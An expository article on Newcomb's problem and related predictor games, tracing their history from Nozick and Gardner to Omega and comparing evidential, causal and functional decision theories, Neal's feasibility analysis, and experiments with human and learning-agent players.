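# Games with a predictor: Newcomb's problem, Omega, and when honest reports pay

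## What the games consist of

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A player faces two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A being with an excellent record of predicting people has already forecast the player's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows all of this except the forecast, and the contents of the boxes will not change before the choice.

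Philosophers and others have since built a family of games around such a being. In some it pays for a choice, in others for a statement or a probability forecast, and in a few for what the player believes. The games are interesting because either of two rules that hold nearly everywhere else can fail when a good enough predictor sets the payment. The first is that the option with the best effects is also the one a person would be most glad to learn they had taken. The second is that someone paid for accurate forecasts does well to say what they think.

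### Where the problem and the name came from

According to Benford (2010), writing with David Wolpert, the problem was stated in 1960 by William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. Newcomb never published it, but he discussed it with friends. One of them, the Princeton physicist Martin David Kruskal, told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it in 1963, at a cocktail party if Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) is right. Nozick (1969) published the first analysis, *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, in a volume honouring the philosopher Carl Hempel. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) record in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that he returned to the problem in 1974 and again in a 1993 book.

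The wider public met the problem in July 1973 through Martin Gardner's "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American*. Gardner gave a second column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (March 1974), to Nozick, who had read more than 650 pages of readers' letters. (The column dates Nozick's paper to 1970, but the volume containing it is dated 1969.) Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some form of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist without contradiction. People who write to magazines are not a representative sample, but these readers favored one box by more than two to one, whereas Nozick's impression had been that people divide almost evenly and that each half thinks the other is being silly. Slate reports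 that Newcomb himself favored taking one box.

Nozick did not name his predictor. In the 1969 paper it is a friendly being from another planet with an advanced science. In the 1974 column it is a graduate student from another planet checking a theory of human psychology or, if the reader prefers, God. "Omega" became the usual name through *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a blog post of 31 January 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality. Yudkowsky (2008) retells the story with a superintelligence from another galaxy "whom we shall call Omega". The post is now on LessWrong, a community blog that opened about a year later, where other writers soon used Omega in games of their own.

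### What Omega is like

Omega's character consists of stipulations, and most of them exist to stop the player from escaping the problem by doubting its premises.

The predictor's most important feature is its accuracy, the probability that its prediction matches what the agent does. Unless a game specifies otherwise, this probability is the same for every option. LessWrong's entry on Omega allows for either a perfect or an almost perfect predictor, and compares it to Laplace's demon, the imaginary intellect that could compute the whole future from the present state of every particle. If Omega cannot err, nobody ever takes both boxes and finds the million, so it is unclear what it means to ask what a player would get by doing so. Nozick avoided this problem by making the prediction "almost certainly" correct, though a numerical probability is clearer. Yudkowsky's Omega has been right on all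 100 observed occasions, which is strong evidence of high accuracy but does not establish that Omega is perfect.

Omega is also truthful. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes it as "absolutely honest and trustworthy, no word-twisting", so the player can take the announced rule as the real one. The player's confidence in Omega is a given of the thought experiment, like the frictionless pulley in a physics exercise. Readers have repeatedly pointed out that nobody should trust a stranger with two boxes this much. When a commenter under Nesov's post raised the stakes from $100 to fifteen human lives, another replied that the player was more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. This seems right about real life, but it doesn't help with the thought experiment.

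The third trait is indifference. Omega applies its rule without wanting to help the player or catch the player out, so there is no point in bargaining with it or guessing at its motives. This makes "game" a slightly loose word, since a player in game theory has preferences over the outcomes and picks a strategy to serve them.

A longer and partly joking list on LessWrong adds further stipulations, and each one closes a particular exit:

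- Omega deals with a given person only once, so the player has no reputation to build.
- It leaves before the result is known.
- It uses no time travel, so the player's choice does not reach back and cause the prediction.
- It uses no mind control, so the choice remains the player's own.
- Its detailed models of people have no experiences, so a player who is wondering about the boxes can be sure of not being one of the models.
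- It earns its prize money by selling electricity, so nobody else is poorer for the player's winnings.

In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the $1,000 box bursts into flames if the player leaves it behind, so that a generous player can't leave the money for someone else.

### Credences, decision theories and reports

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of $5.

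That definition doesn't specify which probabilities to use, and the two oldest theories in this debate use different ones. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells an agent to choose the option with the highest expected value, weighting outcomes by the credences it would have on learning that it had chosen that option. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the one most philosophers knew in 1969, works this way, as the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a Cambridge University Press book explains. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells an agent to choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value, ignoring what the choice reveals about facts already settled.

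Nozick's letter in Gardner describes a case in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. A man knows that his father was one of two people, one of whom died young of an inherited disease. The gene for the disease also makes people inclined towards scholarship. The man would slightly prefer being an academic to being a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be a sign that he carries the gene. If he applies EDT in the most direct way, he plays baseball, because that would be evidence that he doesn't carry the gene. If he applies CDT, he goes to graduate school, because his choice of career can't change who his father was. Nozick called the EDT reasoning "perfectly wild" and expected everyone to agree.

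Far fewer people agree about the boxes, where CDT leads to taking both and EDT to taking only the opaque one. Nozick warned in the same letter against settling a hard case just by finding an easy one that resembles it. He thought that anyone who makes the comparison must also explain why the hard case seems less clear, without appealing to anything that would justify deciding the two cases differently.

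Both theories, as usually stated, compare an agent's options at the moment of choice. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face. The outcome of Nesov's game depends on the player's policy. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the player for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 on tails. A player can have the policy "pay if asked" even if the coin lands heads and Omega never asks.

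The remaining terms concern what an agent says. A *report* is the probability or statement that the agent gives, whatever it privately thinks. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain has reported 0.7. An *honest report* equals the credence the agent holds after making the report, so the forecaster's report is honest if their credence in rain is then 0.7. The timing doesn't matter for rain, because forecasts don't affect it. It would matter for a respected banker who thinks a rival bank will probably survive the week. If the banker says so with a hint of doubt, depositors may hurry to withdraw their money, and the banker's own credence that the bank will survive ought to drop.

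### What the payment depends on

The *payoff rule* determines how much the player receives, given what the player does or says, the prediction, and the state of the world. Changing this rule changes the game, even if the boxes, the money and Omega stay the same. For example, if Omega filled the opaque box when it expected the player to take *both* boxes, everyone should take both, and CDT and EDT would agree on this.

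The rule has to cover every case, and it is easy to leave one out. In Nozick's version, the being leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the player will let a random event decide. Yudkowsky's retelling lacks this clause, so a player who consults a Geiger counter could spoil Omega's record, unless Omega can predict radioactive decay. Some of Gardner's correspondents looked for similar gaps. One would take only the $1,000 box. Another would ask a bystander, before choosing, to pay $10,000 for the contents of whatever he was about to take. These ingenious answers address a different problem, one with more options than Newcomb allowed.

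The games also assume that the player wants only the payment. Isaac Asimov wrote in that he would take both boxes as a gesture for free will and accept the lost million as its price. His choice may well be sensible given what he cares about, but we learn little from it about how to get the most money. William Riker, a political scientist, suggested that people who take one box and people who take both value money differently. Nozick replied that people who disagree about the boxes need not disagree about ordinary gambles, where such a difference ought to show.

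Across the family of games, the payment can depend on four kinds of thing:

- The act. Whoever takes the clear box gets its $1,000, whatever anyone predicted.
- A prediction of the act. The opaque box pays for what Omega expected the player to do, and in Nesov's game the predicted act belongs to a situation that may never arise.
- The truth of what the player says. Omega asks whether it will rain tomorrow and pays $100 for a correct answer. If the answer is a probability, Omega needs a scoring rule, a formula that pays for the report according to what then happens.
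- The belief the player holds. Omega reads the player's credence directly from the brain and pays $100 to anyone who is certain of rain, whatever the player says and whatever the weather does.

Newcomb's problem combines an act with a prediction, and Newcomb thought of a variant that also involves arithmetic. The predictor writes down an expression for a whole number, and the player gets the million only if the number is prime. The predictor writes a prime exactly when it expects the player to take only the opaque box. Newcomb meant this as a difficulty for anyone who thinks the choice causes the earlier prediction, since no choice can make a number prime. Nozick thought such a person could easily reply that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, not whether that number is prime.

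People who study these games want to know which decision procedure does best in them, but much of their disagreement is about what "best" means. One can rank procedures by how much money their followers collect, or by whether each choice gets the most out of the situation at the time. Nozick noticed that readers who favoured taking both boxes expected to get $1,000 and still thought it the right choice. Theorists have argued over EDT and CDT for decades, and Yudkowsky notes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that many are unhappy with both.

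The games that pay for words or beliefs also raise the question of when saying what one believes is the best move. It seems to be when one forecasts tomorrow's rain and is paid sensibly for accuracy. The question gets harder when Omega pays for something other than accuracy, or when the forecast changes the outcome. Omega can face the second difficulty itself. Suppose it considers telling a stranger, "I predict that you will give me $5." Most people would keep their money, so an Omega that is both accurate and truthful cannot say this to them, however well it knows them. It has to look for a prediction that will still be true after the stranger has heard it.

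## Newcomb's problem: payment for a predicted choice

Newcomb's problem has four possible outcomes, one for each combination of choice and prediction.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take one box mostly compare the top left cell with the bottom right, since those are the outcomes when Omega is right, and $1,000,000 is much more than $1,000. People who take both boxes compare the two cells within each column, because Omega has already settled the column and the lower cell is $1,000 better in either one.

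### The two calculations

Suppose Omega predicts either choice with accuracy R. Someone who takes only the opaque box gets the million with probability R, so under EDT that option has an expected value of $1,000,000R. Someone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million if Omega was wrong, for an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − R). When R is 0.9, these values are $900,000 and $101,000.

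Under EDT, the two options have equal expected payoffs at R = 0.5005, and EDT takes one box whenever R is higher. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the million is a thousand times the sure prize. If the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the clear one, the threshold would be 0.55. In general, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

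CDT weights the outcomes by the player's credence c that the million is already in the box. This credence is the same for both options, because the choice cannot change what is in the box. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000c and taking both is worth 1,000,000c + 1,000. The second box adds $1,000 whatever c is, and R does not enter the calculation.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a formal version, using equations that make each variable a function of its causes and some random noise. Let A be 1 if the player takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if Omega predicts both boxes and 0 otherwise. With x for the small prize and z for the large one, the payment is

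U = xA + z(1 − Y).

The equation for Y contains the player's traits and the decision theory the player follows, but it doesn't contain A, because the prediction comes first. EDT picks the act with the highest average payment among the players who in fact choose it. CDT picks the act with the highest average payment if someone intervened to make every player choose it and left the other equations alone. Such an intervention can't change Y, so it always favours both boxes, by exactly x. EDT takes one box when

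P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z.

If Omega is equally accurate about everyone, the left side is 2R − 1, which gives 0.5005 again. The inequality also covers predictors that are more accurate about one kind of player than the other. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem. Stalnaker assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by predicting both boxes for everybody. Despite that accuracy, the left side is zero, and EDT agrees with CDT that the player should take both. For EDT to recommend one box, Omega's predictions have to differ between the people who take one box and the people who take two.

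Nozick's predictor is almost certain to be right, but he presumed that if its accuracy were only 60%, each of us would take both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box even then, since one box is worth $600,000 on average and both are worth $401,000. Neal thinks Nozick was also wrong about what people would do. Recent philosophers often set the predictor's accuracy at 90%. Arif Ahmed, who has defended EDT at length, and Huw Price use 95%, and they argue that taking one box has the better average return. As Neal points out, their argument works just as well at 51%, where the averages are $510,000 and $491,000. Anyone who takes one box at 99% and both at 60% must have a reason other than average returns.

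### What the dominance argument needs

An option *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Taking both boxes dominates taking only the opaque one, because it pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Nozick imagined a friend sitting behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one through its open back. The friend is not allowed to speak but, whatever is inside, hopes the player takes both.

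Dominance reasoning goes wrong when the choice affects the state. A student might think, "I will either pass the exam or fail it, and in both cases I would rather have spent the evening at the cinema." This overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance is therefore safe to use only when the state is independent of the choice, and that independence can be causal or probabilistic. The contents of the box are *causally* independent of the choice, which is enough for CDT, but they are not *probabilistically* independent of it, because learning that someone took one box makes it more likely that the million was there. A follower of EDT can therefore accept every comparison in the table and still deny that dominance applies.

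The argument also depends on the usual assumptions that the player cares only about the money and has only the two options in the table.

### Whether anyone could run the game

Some philosophers have doubted that anyone could ever face Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation could satisfy everything people naturally take the problem to specify, including its highly accurate predictor. Ahmed, although he defends EDT's answer, calls the situation "science-fictional" and doesn't expect anyone ever to face it. José Luis Bermúdez judged in 2018 that none of the real situations others had proposed as Newcomb problems qualified. He challenged them to describe a case fully and explain how a rational person could come to have the required conditional probabilities.

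Neal takes up the challenge in a paper of August 2026, beginning with thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Most of them make explicit what people already assume. The players are humans from a population that includes some who take one box, some who take both, and at least some who think carefully. The predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future. It examines each player in one room, makes its prediction and fills the boxes. The player then goes into a second room with plenty of time, pencil and paper, and may change their mind there. The player plays once, knows R on good evidence, and values the outcomes in proportion to the money.

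The order of events matters because thinking done before the examination could affect the prediction. Neal also notes that the players can't all be perfectly rational, because they would then all make the same choice and predicting it would take no skill.

The hardest condition to meet is that the player must believe the predictor is right with probability R in their own case, for either choice, after taking into account everything they know about themselves. It isn't enough for an outside observer to find that the predictor is right that often. Neal illustrates the difficulty with a story from an earlier paper by Christopher Viger and colleagues. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, which Viger and colleagues seem to think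 makes her look foolish. But her classmates had just jeered at someone for taking one box, so she could work out how philosophy students choose and infer that the opaque box was empty before choosing. For her this was no longer a Newcomb problem, and most followers of EDT would also take both boxes if they knew the opaque one was empty.

### Neal's statistical predictor

Neal's own predictor groups people by features such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then finds how often the members of each group take one box. Suppose one group is 80% of the population and 5% of its members take one box, while 55% of the other group do. If the predictor predicts that each player will do what most of their group does, it will be right for 73% of those who take one box and 89% of those who take both. To make the two rates equal, it predicts one box for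 everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right for 77% of each kind of player, far above the threshold.

The predictor can't get its statistics by asking people what they would do, since people often act differently when the money is real. Neal proposes that it instead stage fraudulent games for a sample of people, showing them faked evidence of an accuracy it doesn't yet have and recording their choices. If the results would not support the accuracy it claimed, it tries again with a lower claim on new people, until the claimed accuracy matches the accuracy it can achieve. After that, the games are genuine. Neal concedes that there might be no accuracy above 0.5005 at which the two match, but he considers this unlikely because people's behaviour differs between groups in many other ways.

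How far players should trust the prediction then depends on what they know about the scheme. A player who knows their own group and how the predictor treats it has a fixed credence that the million is there, and their choice adds no evidence. If the groups depend on something like brain volume or gene variants, players won't know which one they belong to. Their choice is then evidence about their group, and they should trust the prediction to degree R. In an intermediate case, players know their group but have no idea how its members choose. In one of Neal's examples with an overall accuracy of 0.7, someone in a group with 80% of the population should trust the prediction to degree 0.717, and someone in the other group to degree 0.631.

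In a more extreme example, the players know the sizes of the groups and start with definite opinions about how people in each group choose. A member of the small group who takes one box should then give the predictor a 0.769 chance of being right, while one who takes both should give it only a 0.287 chance. Neal counts this as a clear violation of his condition. Yet the chance of the million is 0.769 with one box and 0.713 with both, so EDT still prefers one box by a wide margin. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary to make EDT and CDT disagree, which helps Neal's case that such a game is feasible.

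Nobody has run the scheme, but Neal only needs it to be easy to imagine without magic or future technology. It also seems to meet Bermúdez's request for a complete description that explains the probabilities. Mackie's doubt was about a highly accurate predictor, and sorting people into groups will not produce one.

### Why Neal takes both boxes against this predictor

Neal approaches Newcomb's problem through a case on which nearly everyone agrees. In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan enjoys smoking and wonders whether to take it up. This problem has the same structure as Nozick's story of the would-be scholar and the inherited disease. Ahmed agrees with followers of CDT that Susan should smoke.

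EDT appears to forbid smoking, since smoking would be evidence that Susan has the lesion. Defenders of EDT usually answer with the *tickle defence*, which holds that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, so Susan already has this evidence once she notices the desire (the tickle). Smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so under EDT she can smoke for the enjoyment.

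Neal changes the story so that this answer isn't available. Everyone has the same desire to smoke and knows the facts, and the lesion works by influencing which decision rule people follow. Susan now feels no tickle before the decision itself, so EDT tells her to abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke here too. Ahmed had dismissed this kind of lesion as absurd, arguing that a realistic one would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the link with cancer. Neal replies that we can suppose everybody has heard of it. The case is far-fetched, as the original lesion was.

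He next describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose the players are adults in Toronto who know that either 80% or 20% of them take one box, but not which. The predictor has found out by sampling. It puts the million in every player's opaque box if the share is 80%, and leaves all the opaque boxes empty if it is 20%.

A player who starts with even credences, and who regards themselves as a typical Torontonian, can treat their own choice as a sample of one. If they take one box, their credence that most people do becomes

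(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If they take both, the same calculation gives a credence of 0.8 that most people take both. Under EDT, one box is therefore worth $800,000 and both boxes are worth $201,000, just as in the standard game with an accuracy of 0.8. But if most people in Toronto take one box, players who take one get $1,000,000 and players who take both get $1,001,000. If most people take both, those players get nothing and $1,000 respectively. Taking one box seems to give a player only a hopeful feeling while opening it. Players who take both are $1,000 richer in either case, so the wealth of one-boxers is no argument for taking one box here.

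In the standard game, one-boxers do leave with more on average, so the comparison with Toronto doesn't settle the matter. Neal argues that the games should be treated alike because the link between choice and prediction has the same kind of explanation in both. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and family ties. Some of these differences affect how people think about the boxes, and the predictor may be using church rolls, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that a player who knew exactly how all this worked would take both boxes, and that a player who doesn't know should do the same, because the conclusion holds for every way it might work.

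Ahmed rejects that last inference. He was answering John Pollock, who had imagined that the predictor bases the prediction on a gene and that the player can pay $500 for a genetic test. After the test the player would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock saw no point in paying for it and concluded that the player should take both boxes straight away. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because the player's choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. Assuming that this makes no difference amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

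It is a good reply, and Neal responds mostly by suggesting that people resist taking both boxes because they can't picture the many causes that might be at work, or because they find a single gene unrealistic. He may be right about many people who take one box, but Ahmed's distinction doesn't depend on a failure to picture anything. Neal's better argument is that a follower of EDT would pay for a test in the revised smoking case and then smoke whatever it showed, which he finds clearly irrational.

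The predictor's mechanism also matters when Sjölander models how average payments would change if a whole population were taught a given decision theory. A predictor that goes by age and sex would make the same predictions as before, so a population taught CDT would average $1,000 more per person than one taught EDT. A predictor that can detect the theory itself would change its predictions. EDT then does better if teaching it instead of CDT lowers the probability of a two-box prediction by more than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

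### A predictor that simulates the player

Statistics about groups can't give an accuracy of 0.9999, because someone's choice may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal thinks a predictor this good would have to scan the player's brain and run a detailed simulation of the player thinking in a simulated room. He also assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. On that view, the simulation is conscious and has the same thoughts as the player. So a player who knows how the prediction works can't tell whether they are the person or the simulation.

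This changes CDT's answer. If the player is the real one, taking one box instead of both loses $1,000. If the player is the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put the million in the real box. With even credences, the causal gain from taking one box is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

CDT recommends taking one box regardless of the accuracy. EDT does too, with an expected advantage of $999,000 × R. By the same arithmetic, CDT would still recommend one box if the player's credence in being the simulation were one in a thousand, or slightly less.

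Neal needs two assumptions for this. The first is that the simulation cares what happens to the real player, since it will presumably cease to exist before anybody spends the money. A player who cares only about their own winnings should decide as if they were real, and then CDT takes both boxes as usual. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the two are so alike and neither knows which one it is. The second assumption is that the simulation has experiences. The joking list of Omega's traits on LessWrong rules that out, and Neal says that if the simulation were a "zombie", with no inner life, he would treat the case like prediction from groups. His different verdicts on the two cases therefore depend on a disputed theory of consciousness.

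Another objection is that a simulating Omega lies. It tells the player that it has already filled the boxes, which is false when the simulated player hears it. Neal's own conditions raise the same difficulty, because a player who may be a simulation can't be sure that the contents of the boxes are already fixed. If this disqualifies the case, he says, then a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. Mackie would then be largely right about the version he had in mind.

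Omega might avoid the lie by predicting without simulating. A programmer who sees that a long function always ends by returning 42 doesn't have to run the rest of it. But the programmer can skip the rest because it doesn't affect the answer, while much of what a person thinks about the boxes does affect what they do. Omega could also say something true in both settings: "Either I am simulating you now, or I have already filled the boxes." A follower of CDT who cares about the real player would then take one box, and the disagreement that made the problem interesting would disappear.

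It is also unclear how closely a computation must resemble the player before the player should wonder whether they are that computation. A rough or encrypted model of someone's reasoning might predict them well. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as determining what the same decision procedure does wherever it runs. It therefore recommends taking one box without requiring the player to identify their copies, although it needs some account of what counts as the same procedure.

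Physics may limit how accurate the simulation can be. Quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown physical state exactly, and Neal expects that even a small error would change the predicted choice for some people. This limit doesn't apply to an AI program on an ordinary digital computer. Omega could copy the program, run the copy faster in an identical artificial setting and predict the choice perfectly. Neal sets that case aside as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs amount to two minds or one.

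If the simulations are somewhat unreliable, Omega may run several of them to improve its prediction, and Neal finds that the player may then do best to choose at random. In a made-up example, a player takes one box with probability 0.8, and Omega runs 101 simulations, each with its own random outcome, and goes by the majority. The majority will almost certainly take one box, so the million will be there, and one time in five the real player will take the extra $1,000 as well. The player receives about $1,000,200 on average, slightly more than the $1,000,000 from always taking one box. The gain disappears if the simulations can reproduce the real player's random outcome.

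Neal regards Nozick's clause against random choices as no better motivated than a clause against players who use logarithms. But allowing random choices creates a problem for him. If half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, a predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. Yet a player who has settled on 0.8 knows what the prediction was, so the outcome of the randomization is no longer evidence about it. For such cases, Neal suggests the weaker condition that the player's credence in a correct prediction should be R before randomizing.

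### What people and learning programs choose

In an experiment published in 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried the problem on 40 people. After several dozen questions, mostly about other games, each person read that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their final choice. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters said that 92% of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. Under EDT, these figures make taking one box worth 230 points and taking both worth 62.5. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box, compared with 71% of Gardner's letter writers who picked a side.

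The program didn't exist. Neal also advises caution because about a dollar was at stake and people had little time or motive to think hard. But Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Still, with prizes of 20 and 250 points, the threshold accuracy is only 0.54, so a real predictor of this kind seems feasible.

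Shafir and Tversky suggested that people take one box because of "quasi-magical thinking", acting as though they could bring about something already settled. In their Prisoner's Dilemma games, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Some people refused when told what the other player had done, whether or not the other had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. This pattern gives the theory some support, but a consistent follower of EDT could show it too, because until one knows what the other player did, one's own choice is evidence about it.

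A 2026 experiment used a learning program as the player. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that ranks its policies by how well each would do in the worst case it considers possible. They put $1 in the clear box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent picks a probability p of taking one box, and the predictor reads p and predicts one box with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R). The average payment for a policy is therefore

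10[p(2R − 1) + (1 − R)] + (1 − p).

The expected payoff rises with p when R is above 0.55 and falls with p when R is below it. On average over 1,000 episodes, the agent made the choice that earns the most, taking one box when R was above 0.55 and both when R was below it.

The result shows less than it may seem to, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They describe the agent as outperforming those that follow classical decision theories, but for Newcomb's problem they compare its results only with the calculated optimum. The predictor also reads the policy after the agent picks it, so the policy causes the prediction, and a follower of CDT who could choose a policy before the prediction would pick the same one.

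An agent may instead learn the value of each action from experience. For any fixed p, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever action the agent draws, so taking both boxes pays $1 more on average. An agent that keeps shifting towards the action with the better average will end up taking both boxes, and will usually find the opaque one empty. James Bell and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. Learners that estimate the values of actions can settle only on a policy whose every action looks best when the predictor already expects that policy, and such a policy need not be the one that earns the most.

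## Payment for what the agent would have done

In Newcomb's problem, Omega pays according to its prediction of a choice that the player then makes. In other games, it pays according to what the player would do in a situation that never happens. An EDT agent wins the million in Newcomb's problem but does as badly as a CDT agent in several of these other games, because both agents evaluate each choice given everything they have learned by then.

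### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's game, Omega appears after a coin has landed tails and asks the player for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 to a player it expected to pay on tails. *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out the easy reasons for handing over the money. The player will never meet Omega again, and paying changes nothing else in the world. The coin is also deterministic, so the player can't hope that another version of them receives the $10,000 in a different branch of a quantum universe.

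If Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

before the toss, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. With an accuracy of R, paying is worth $5,000R − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − R), since Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying comes out ahead when R is above 0.505. The threshold follows the same formula as in Newcomb's problem.

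Suppose the player hears about the game before the toss and can precommit, for example by signing a contract that costs them $1,000 if they refuse to pay Omega. If Omega hasn't yet made its prediction, a follower of CDT signs because signing causes Omega to expect payment, and a follower of EDT signs too. If Omega has already made its prediction, the follower of CDT sees no point in signing, but the follower of EDT still signs because signing is evidence that the prediction was favourable.

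In Nesov's version, the player learns of the game only after the toss, when it is too late for a contract. A follower of CDT refuses to pay because paying would cause a loss of $100 and no gain. A follower of EDT also refuses, because it already knows the coin landed tails. Omega's prediction mattered only on heads, so good news about it now has no value, and learning that one had paid would only be bad news. An agent that chooses policies still uses the odds from before the toss. It compares an expected gain of $4,950 with nothing, picks "pay on tails", and hands over the money because the coin landed tails.

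A commenter under Nesov's post tried to make paying feel natural with an example. Two tickets remain in a lottery, each costs $100, and one of them wins $10,000. A friend buys one for you while you are out, and it loses. The commenter asked whether you owe the friend $100, and another reader thought so. Others answered that repaying a friend is an investment in the friendship, and that nothing in the story makes the winnings depend on whether you would have covered a loss.

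The same structure can arise without anyone announcing a prediction. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says p = 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing when she draws low, but Bob infers that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar when she draws high, for an average loss of 50 cents. When Alice draws a low card, hiding it therefore loses her 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high.

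### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Omega puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the player, on seeing both boxes full, would take the million and leave the $1,000.

Followers of both CDT and EDT would promise to leave the $1,000 if they could precommit before the prediction. Without that commitment, a follower of CDT who sees two full boxes compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. A follower of EDT also takes both, because they can already see the million and their choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Omega predicts this, so followers of either theory will nearly always find the second box empty and get only $1,000.

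An agent may choose its policy using the odds from before it looked. If Omega is right 99% of the time and the agent's policy is to leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full, the agent gets the million 99% of the time and $1,000 otherwise, or $990,010 on average. (The rule covers only the response to two full boxes, so the agent can take the $1,000 when the other box is empty.) Always taking both boxes averages $11,000.

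In the opaque game, taking one box averages $990,000, so seeing the contents is worth $10 to this agent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts that improvement in the theory's favour. For a follower of EDT, the same information cuts the average from $990,000 to $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would pay to wear a blindfold, and they count this against EDT on the principle that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something.

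The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the students in his class who took one box did so for the reason EDT gives. After some discussion, many agreed that they would also leave the $1,000 when both boxes were transparent. They argued that a commitment to one box makes the million likely to be there, which is an argument about policies. Their answers suggest that some people who take one box aren't following EDT at all, though one undergraduate class is weak evidence.

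### Parfit's hitchhiker and the truth of a promise

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine there. The driver can't enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a follower of CDT sees that paying would only cause a loss. A follower of EDT already knows that the driver has rescued it, so it would regard paying as bad news. Both can foresee in the desert that they won't pay. Saying "I will pay" would therefore be a lie, which the driver would probably detect, and if they honestly say "I won't pay", the driver will leave them to die. Both would gladly bind themselves to pay if they could, but a promise alone doesn't change the choice at the cash machine for an agent that cares only about its own losses.

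An agent that chooses its policy in advance can promise to pay and then do so. This costs it $10,990 on average, counting the 1% chance that the driver mistakes its honest promise for a lie. Promising and then keeping the money would cost it $990,000 on average.

Rescue here depends on what the hitchhiker says about its own later act. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely only has to say so to be honest. To promise honestly, the hitchhiker has to expect to pay, and an agent that knows itself can expect this only if it really will. Handing over the $1,000 in the city makes the earlier promise true. Honesty is the best move for an agent that will pay, but an agent that knows it won't pay can't be both honest and rescued.

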